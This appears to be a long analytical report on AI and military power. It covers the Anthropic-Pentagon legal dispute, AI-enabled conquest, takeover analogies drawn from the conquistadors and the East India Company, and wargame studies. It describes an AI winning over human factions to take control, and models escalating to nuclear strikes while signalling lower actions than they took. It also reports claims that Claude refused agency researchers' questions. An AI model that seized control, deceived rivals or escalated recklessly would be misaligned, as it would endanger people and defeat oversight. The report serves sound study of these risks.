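Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded two uses of its Claude models: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump then ordered all federal agencies, on 27 February, to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it.

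The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticising the government's position. She also noted, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, that days before the designation Hegseth had proposed to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. That would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

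On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains how both rulings can stand. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, does not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it does. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

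The Pentagon argues that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate, because the law already limits them and officials are accountable for their decisions in a way that company executives are not. A refusal during an operation could also cost lives. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised.

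According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and it worries about how AI surveillance would affect civil life. The company had stated its limits openly, and the department could have bought from someone else. Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers, but found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models and no backdoor into those already deployed in national security systems. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic said in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the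 full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before.

Neither court found that anyone was planning a coup, but each side objected to a kind of control that Forethought also warns about. Anthropic's terms would have kept soldiers, who could refuse orders, involved in lethal decisions. The Pentagon feared that a company outside the chain of command could determine what military software would do. The dispute also weakens Forethought's point about contracts. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company and look for a supplier with fewer restrictions. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. Even then, an illegal order would fail only if the machines or the people working beside them refused to carry it out.

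## Could AI make it easier to conquer and hold territory?

People who seize their own government take over a working army, tax office and police force, while an invader faces resistance from those institutions. The invader must first take the territory, which mostly means defeating an army, and then hold it, which means stopping millions of inhabitants from driving the invader out. AI might help much more with one of these tasks than with the other.

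### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the ratio of the cost of taking ground to the cost of defending it. If an attacker needs forces worth $3 billion to beat defending forces worth $1 billion, defence has the advantage, and only a much richer state can expect to conquer its neighbour. A weapon that makes both armies twice as effective leaves this ratio unchanged.

The number of weapons can matter as much as the type. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that when both sides add forces, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose one drone team can guard one kilometre of a 100-kilometre front. With 50 teams on each side, half the front is open and an attacker can drive through a gap. With 200 on each side, the defender can cover the whole front, and the attacker must fight wherever it goes. AI that let one pilot fly ten drones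 could therefore help attackers where defenders are few, and defenders where they are already numerous.

### Drones and robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the main current evidence on how these weapons affect conquest. Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials credit unmanned systems with more than 80% of the Russian targets their forces destroy. Human pilots control most of these machines. AI searches video for vehicles and positions, and it can keep an attack drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

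In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. He did not say where, and nobody could independently verify the claim. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times thought the statement was mainly a public relations move (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026).

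Two days later, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade described one of its own operations from the summer of 2025. According to TAG24's *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, infantry had twice tried and failed to storm a Russian bunker, with loss of life. The brigade then sent four remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying more than 60 pounds of explosives. The first blew up the entrance. The second stopped outside, and the soldiers in the bunker wrote on cardboard that they were surrendering. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points to a different unit, the Khartiya brigade, so it is uncertain which operation Zelensky meant.

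A larger attempt seems to have gone badly. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) describes Russian footage of an attack near Lyman by 28 Ukrainian robots. One report dates the footage to 28 October. Eighteen of the robots reportedly carried pairs of grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight had explosive charges. Russian sources say drones destroyed them all. Ukraine had not confirmed the attack by 6 November.

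Robots are far more common in supply and rescue work. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), and over 25,000 in August alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, explains why infantry combat is harder for them. Robots on wheels or tracks cannot cross much of the ground that a soldier can climb or wade through. Jamming, weather and hills interrupt radio control, while a fibre-optic cable limits the robot's range and can snap. A robot that drove itself would avoid both problems, but it would need either expensive computing power on board or a link to a computer elsewhere, which an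 enemy can also jam.

### How much ground changed hands

Russia took more than 5,600 square kilometres in 2025, or 0.94% of Ukraine, according to an AFP analysis in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Makes Biggest Territorial Gains in 2025* (2026). The analysis used data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, and included land that Moscow claimed without confirmation. Charter 97's *ISW* (2026), a Belarusian news report from December, gives just over 4,500 square kilometres for 2025 and less than 200 for 2026. The counts vary with the method. For November 2025, AFP counted 701 square kilometres and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState counted 505, according to Goyette's *Ukraine war latest*.

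Russia's defence ministry disputes the slowdown. In September 2026 it claimed to have captured 5,300 square kilometres since the start of the year, according to Jornal Económico's *Rússia reivindica captura de 5.300 km2 de território ucraniano em 2026* (2026). The ISW figures are more credible because its analysts check claims against geolocated images. Those figures show that Russia lost a little ground in September and October and gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*.

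Both sides took much more ground than the small net change suggests. Fakty ICTV's *Skilky terytorii okupuvala Rosiia u lystopadi 2026 roku* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same month, says that Russian forces captured or consolidated 197 square kilometres while Ukrainian forces liberated or cleared 214. Subtracting one total from the other does not give the net figure, partly because Russian soldiers had also slipped into areas they did not control. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses that month at 68,104 killed or seriously wounded, or about 3,400 for each square kilometre of net gain. That count comes from Russia's enemy, and the ratio falls to about 350 if the losses are divided by the 197 square kilometres instead of the net gain.

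### Who benefits from the drones

Drones make it hard to gather forces for an attack, because each army can see and hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front. On 27 October 2025, Russia sent 29 armoured vehicles towards two villages near Dobropillia, in small groups and in weather that it hoped would blind the drones. Ukrainian units said they used mines, artillery and drones to stop the attack, and destroyed 15 of the vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Six-hour tank assault, 29 armored vehicles, zero breakthroughs* (2025).

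But Russia made its largest gains since 2022 that same year, when drones were already widespread. About 40% of the land it took in November 2025 was near Huliaipole, on a stretch of front that saw only 16% of its assaults. Goyette quotes an analysis that attributes this to poor coordination between the Ukrainian units there. Ukraine has attacked successfully too. Its 3rd Army Corps says it regained 277 square kilometres near Lyman in 2026, in an operation that jammed Russian drones and sent robots to explode inside fortifications. Zelensky claims that an offensive around Oleksandrivka regained another 875 square kilometres, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026).

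Attackers can still advance if they suppress the other side's drones or find a disorganised defence, but they do not get far. Russia seized more than 60,000 square kilometres in early 2022, when Ukraine had barely mobilised. At its 2025 pace, it would need more than 80 years to take the rest of the country. On balance, the war suggests that drones have so far helped defenders, though troop numbers, supplies and fortifications also changed on both sides over the same period.

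More autonomous weapons could change this. Attacking forces in Ukraine lose many soldiers, and a state that could send machines instead might keep attacking for as long as its factories could replace them. The defender could build machines too, and defending would be easier for them. A robot can guard a road without moving, but to attack it must cross craters, trenches and minefields under fire.

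### Garrisons

An invader that defeats a country's army still has to police its population. In 1995 James Quinlivan of RAND compared past operations and noted that British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland had used about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual adopted this ratio as a rule of thumb. By that rule, a country of 40 million would require 800,000 soldiers and police, well over the number of active soldiers in the US Army.

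The rule has weak support. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no threshold at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, and that the size of the force was a poor predictor of who would win. The United States occupied Japan in 1945 with about five soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and met almost no resistance, because the emperor had accepted defeat and Japanese officials kept running the country. The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 had slightly more soldiers per inhabitant and faced years of insurgency. An occupier that keeps the local administration working needs far fewer people than one that has to replace it.

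Machines could take over some of a garrison's work quite easily. A guard post needs at least three people to cover a day in eight-hour shifts, and one reliable robot might replace all three. Cameras and drones can watch roads, pipelines and depots. It is harder to automate searching an apartment block, arresting one person in a crowd, settling a dispute over land or persuading a villager to say who planted a bomb. Today's robots also need operators, and RAND notes that these robots protect soldiers without drastically reducing the number an army needs.

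Chinese authorities in Xinjiang built one of the world's most intensive systems of cameras, checkpoints and data analysis, and advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year while building it. In that case, surveillance technology increased the need for staff, at least at first. Future systems might interpret and act on the data with fewer people, and an occupier willing to starve or kill the inhabitants would need fewer still.

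### Does conquest pay?

Suppose an occupier needs a garrison of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, and each soldier costs $50,000 a year. The garrison then costs $1,000 a year per inhabitant. If each inhabitant produces $5,000 a year, the occupier must extract a fifth of their output to break even. Machines that halved the cost of the garrison would lower this to a tenth, and some conquests that would have lost money would become profitable.

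Whether conquest is worthwhile also depends on how much an occupier can extract. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in 1996 that a ruthless occupier can profit even from a modern industrial country, and pointed to the large payments Nazi Germany took from occupied western Europe. Stephen Brooks replied that this has become harder because advanced production now depends on skilled staff and on suppliers in many countries. An occupier that captured TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan would need engineers to keep working and ASML to keep sending parts from the Netherlands.

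Automation could weaken Brooks's objection. If robots ran the factories, an occupier might not need the engineers' cooperation, though suppliers might be able to disable the machines remotely. An occupier that wanted land, minerals or sites for power stations would need the inhabitants even less. It would then have less reason to treat them well, since it would lose little if they fled. But a state with such robots could also get rich by building at home, and buy most of what it lacked without fighting.

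### A lead large enough to overpower everyone

The Ukrainian evidence comes from two armies with similar technology, but some writers expect AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage, the overwhelming lead defined at the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out their reasoning. First, automated AI research might give one side a widening lead. The leader then has its AI design weapons and run the factories that make them. Eventually it can disable its opponents' defences quickly and with little loss to itself. It uses this power, or threatens to, to shut down every other advanced AI programme, which makes its lead permanent.

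The country leading in AI might gain control over a rival without a war of conquest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines the United States offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on its AI programme in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. The deal would still rest on the threat of force.

Amadori and colleagues contrast this view with what they call the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to do much of today's human work without giving any one actor weapons that defeat all the others. The two sides disagree partly about whether automated research could outpace the slow work of building and testing weapons. Amadori and colleagues also consider it unclear whether a state that won such a race would remain stable internally.

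In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers several routes to a permanent dictatorship, including a totalitarian state that uses AI to conquer the world. He rates this group of scenarios as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and AI-driven war as moderately plausible. He describes his scores as initial intuitions.

Military superiority also helps less with holding territory than with taking it. In 2003, the United States and its allies reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but they never fully pacified Iraq. A decisive strategic advantage would have to include some way of governing the defeated, unless whoever had it wanted only to destroy their weapons and computers and then withdraw.

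### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear-armed state that is losing a war can destroy its attacker's cities. To conquer it safely, an attacker would have to find and disable nearly all of its nuclear forces in a single strike and stop whatever was left. Aschenbrenner claims that an AI lead would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

To destroy all of a defender's missile launchers, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying each one. Suppose the defender has $n$ launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is $p^n$. With 200 launchers and $p = 0.99$, this is about 13%, and on average two survive. Even at $p = 0.999$ the chance is only 82%, so the attacker runs an 18% risk of losing at least one city.

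AI might help in three ways. First, it could search satellite images and other data for mobile launchers and, with enough underwater sensors, for submarines. Second, it could break into the networks that carry launch orders. One successful intrusion might disable every launcher at once, which would make the calculation above misleading. Third, it could improve missile defence. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

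Each of these has an obvious countermeasure. A state can move its launchers more often, build decoys, keep separate command links that do not rely on computers, and deliver warheads by aircraft, ship or drone. AI can help with hiding as well as searching. Amadori and colleagues' list of possible AI weapons includes "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy. Mobile launchers have also been hard to find in the past. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any launchers. Both sensors and the means of deceiving them have improved enormously since then.

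An attacker also cannot rehearse the whole plan. It could test its software against copies of the enemy's systems, but it would have to risk its own cities to find out whether the plan worked. A leader who acted on an AI system's estimate of a 99.9% chance of success would be relying on that estimate being sound. A misaligned AI that did not care about the cities might accept the risk, unless it depended on their power stations and data centres.

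Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong obstacle to conquering a nuclear power outright, and will remain one unless AI makes several kinds of nuclear forces vulnerable at once. They are less effective at preventing smaller losses of territory. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, so an AI-equipped aggressor could start with them.

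### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Aschenbrenner's scenario requires an enormous lead. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that history shows a smaller one can be enough. In his view, an AI that starts with few resources could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. His historical examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about seven years.

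The conquistadors had very few soldiers of their own. Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. Kokotajlo's post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* puts Cortés's army at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up around 1% of it at most. The Spaniards' equipment was better than the Aztecs' but far from invincible, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

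Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey by winning battles and by looking like the leader others will follow. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. This resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers back whichever side they expect to win. On this view, an AI system with no army of its own might win over human factions one at a time, with only modestly better weapons and advice.

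Historians give several reasons to doubt that cunning and technology explain so much. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed much of the population, including the new emperor, before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler some years before Pizarro came, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Afonso no such help. But Afonso mostly took ports and forts, a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

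Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the native allies as rival peoples looking for partners against one another. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down the Aztecs and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. Spain later broke its treaties with them. This account undermines the picture of 1,000 men defeating an empire, but it fits Kokotajlo's diplomatic model fairly well. It also implies that, for the model to work, an AI system would need factions that hated each other more than they feared the AI.

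The three conquests are also a biased sample, because all of them succeeded. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen Spanish parties that found little and starved. Stronger states also repelled Europeans in the same years. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from a base near Canton in 1521, the year the Aztec capital fell. The three conquests show that a small force can sometimes overthrow a much larger state that is already divided or in crisis, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would defeat a united and stable one.

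Securing the new territories took much longer than taking them. The Spaniards at first kept the existing local rulers, tribute system and forced labour, and members of the Inca dynasty held out in the mountains until 1572. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant suggested that for about a generation, a newly conquered region costs more to control than it yields. Kokotajlo answered that empires could never have grown if that were usually true. Mexico is consistent with both positions, because Spain took over a working system of extraction there and so avoided much of the cost.

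### The East India Company

In a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies with Britain's East India Company, founded in 1600. The company minted coins, ran courts, collected taxes and eventually had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. After winning the right to tax Bengal in 1765, it raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received money from it. Mukunda concedes that no AI company has such an army, but he suggests that drones may have made one unnecessary.

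The company's rise again depended on local allies and a weak state. The Mughal Empire had been breaking up for decades. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, the company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated a far larger army, largely because its general, Mir Jafar, had agreed in advance to change sides. Most of the company's soldiers were Indians. Taxes from Bengal then helped pay for further wars, so the company no longer had to rely on profits from trade.

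The East India Company also had its government's permission. It traded under a royal charter, and Parliament tightened its control over the company in stages from 1773. An AI company would need its own government's permission too. The East India Company lost its power after its Indian soldiers led an uprising in 1857. Britain then took over its territory and troops, and ruled India for nearly ninety more years. An army of obedient machines would remove the danger of such an uprising.

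## Do AI models escalate in simulated crises?

Wars can grow out of a crisis that neither government wanted, as each side responds to the other's last move with a stronger one. Armed forces have begun to use language models for analysis and planning, so a model's advice might make such escalation more or less likely. Researchers cannot experiment on real crises, so they test the models in wargames.

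In a wargame, players act as leaders or commanders. They read about a crisis and choose from a set of actions, and the rules or an umpire determine the consequences. When the player is an LLM, researchers put the description and the list of actions in the prompt and record the answer. If the game has further turns, they describe the new situation and ask again. This measures how often a model picks each action under those rules. It doesn't show whether an official would ask the model the same question or follow its answer.

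### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, an agent could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. The simulations started from a peaceful world, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and used one model for all eight countries in each simulation. All five escalated in some form, with sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and most escalated even from the peaceful start. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Because every country ran on the same model, the experiment cannot show whether a model starts conflicts or only responds badly to a rival like itself.

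For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to play a war game in which they advised a US president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game, which had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

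The models imitated the average expert better than disagreement among experts. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The president's orders were to protect American lives, then limit damage to the carrier group, then avoid escalating the crisis. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on the Chinese boats more often, perhaps because avoiding escalation came last.

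### Nuclear crises between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play in pairs as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement, or signal. Both sides chose their actions at the same time.

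The models chose from 30 options, described to them only in words. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that chose the higher number gained territory, and it gained more if the gap was large. A big enough lead ended the game at once. Actions from nuclear signalling (125) upwards also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

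| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the 14 games that each model played, counting a game against itself as two. At least one side reached 450 or above in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. Payne describes this result as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but the count also includes any model that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything, because the scale ranks those threats (850 and 950) above limited nuclear strikes (450 to 725).

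All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that had warned of an imminent enemy first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, a final warning (950) in one and a series of tactical strikes (725) that it described as "controlled" in the other. Accidents then raised both to all-out nuclear war (1,000).

Accidents happened in 86% of games, which is about what the rules would produce. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, 20 of them have an 88% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Because Payne chose the accident rate, the two accidental wars are weak evidence of how often real accidents would start a war, but they illustrate how little room for error remains once a player has escalated that far.

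### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 escalated much more when there was a deadline. In open-ended games it reached 450 only 17% of the time, and it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline it always reached 450 or above, and it won six out of eight. Opponents that had come to expect restraint sometimes failed to predict its escalation. Claude's highest level was typically 850 with or without a deadline.

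Payne suggests that safety training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without access to OpenAI's training data. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. One scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation, and another included the phrase "all options must be considered".

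The rules gave another reason to escalate late. A game ended at its deadline, and the side with more territory won, so a nuclear strike on the last turn could win the game without facing retaliation. In one such game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover". In a real crisis, the other side can still retaliate after a deadline has passed.

In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options below 0, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions (0), in 6.9% of choices. Payne concludes that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing. This is slightly too strong, since moving all forces back to where they started is a kind of withdrawal. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the models read that weakness would drive their allies to the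 rival side. But a symbolic concession (−5) would have lost them hardly any more territory than a return to pre-crisis positions, so the scoring alone does not explain why no model tried one.

Threats seldom worked. The opponent stepped down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. When Claude signalled a low-level action, what it did nearly always matched the signal or fell below it, but in the middle of the scale its action exceeded the signal 70% of the time. Two governments that relied on models that behave this way could not safely trust each other's statements.

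### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models with single questions instead of a long game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

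In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats rather than use.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
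| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Across all the models, all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, though at least four agreed on 67%. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Such prompts accounted for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

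The share of nuclear options depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over all models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models may also predict what a government would do when asked to recommend what it should do. An analyst who wanted an independent view of North Korea's best option might instead get a prediction based on its reputation.

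Adding pressure to the prompts had a smaller effect. In one version, the researchers added that the country's survival was at risk and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek.

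A list of options can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. To check for this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with a "None of the above" option and asked for an alternative. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 in the other areas. Two of the researchers independently judged which listed option was closest to each alternative. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one researcher chose the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Many combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

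The original lists of options therefore seem adequate for measuring escalation but weaker for arms control. When they could only answer yes or no, GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements about 70% of the time. With the extra option, models rejected both answers in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model opposed it in at least 99% of its answers, so a model's behavior in a simulated crisis does not predict its advice on other nuclear policy questions.

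### Why the two nuclear studies look so different

The models in Payne's study reached the nuclear threshold in nearly every game, while those in the benchmark almost never recommended a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference.

Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's 95% is the share of games in which a high-level action happened at least once, whereas the benchmark reports the share of single answers. Suppose a model chooses a nuclear strike 2% of the time, and two copies of it play a 16-turn game. They make 32 choices, and the chance of at least one strike is

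$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%.$$

Payne's figures are also much lower when counted by choice. The models made 28 choices at 450 or above before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%, and that would still include threats against cities.

The rules probably explain most of why GPT-5.2 almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark; counting does not explain it. In the benchmark, the model gave advice once, and no opponent took territory from it if it was too cautious. In Payne's game, it had to win, and it played a leader with a set character. One of the two leaders was "unpredictable" and had a high tolerance for risk. Even in that game, GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline. Jensen and colleagues' sentence about national survival raised the share of nuclear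 options it chose by only a few percentage points, so describing danger seems to matter much less than putting the model in a game it is about to lose.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The benchmark gives a better idea of what a model recommends when asked a single question, while Payne's tournament gives a better idea of what can happen when a model acts repeatedly against a rival under rules that reward escalation. Neither study shows how often models would escalate in a real crisis.

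### How much the objections matter

Fixed lists of options are a bigger problem than the "None of the above" test suggests. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their format leaves out conditional negotiation, consultation with allies, private signals and requests for more information. Officials in a real crisis use all of these, often to avoid the options before them. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike but settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument.

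Critics can also object that models may behave differently in a simulation because nobody dies. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real-world consequences, and the agents still escalated, but a model might recognise an exercise from the way it is written. It is unclear whether this would make it more reckless or more careful. The same objection applies to wargames with human players. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame with senior officials, limited nuclear strikes grew into a full exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken, who took part. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Human players in the same game would be a fairer comparison, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested any.

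A model's recommendations can change with the prompt, which weakens any claim about the model's character. Rivera and colleagues warn that their own wording probably affected their results. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This sensitivity is also a concern for using models as advisers, because a recommendation may depend on details that have nothing to do with the crisis.

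Developers replace their models within months, so every figure here describes a particular version. Newer models do not change in one consistent direction. In the experiment with human experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely than the older GPT-3.5 to fire on Chinese vessels, but they also resembled the experts less overall. A government would need to repeat the tests on each new version and on the whole system it planned to use, because instructions, documents and tools can change the answers.

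### From advice to decisions

Jensen and colleagues report that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all stated in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control. These statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so governments remain free to use AI to prepare the assessments and options that a leader sees beforehand.

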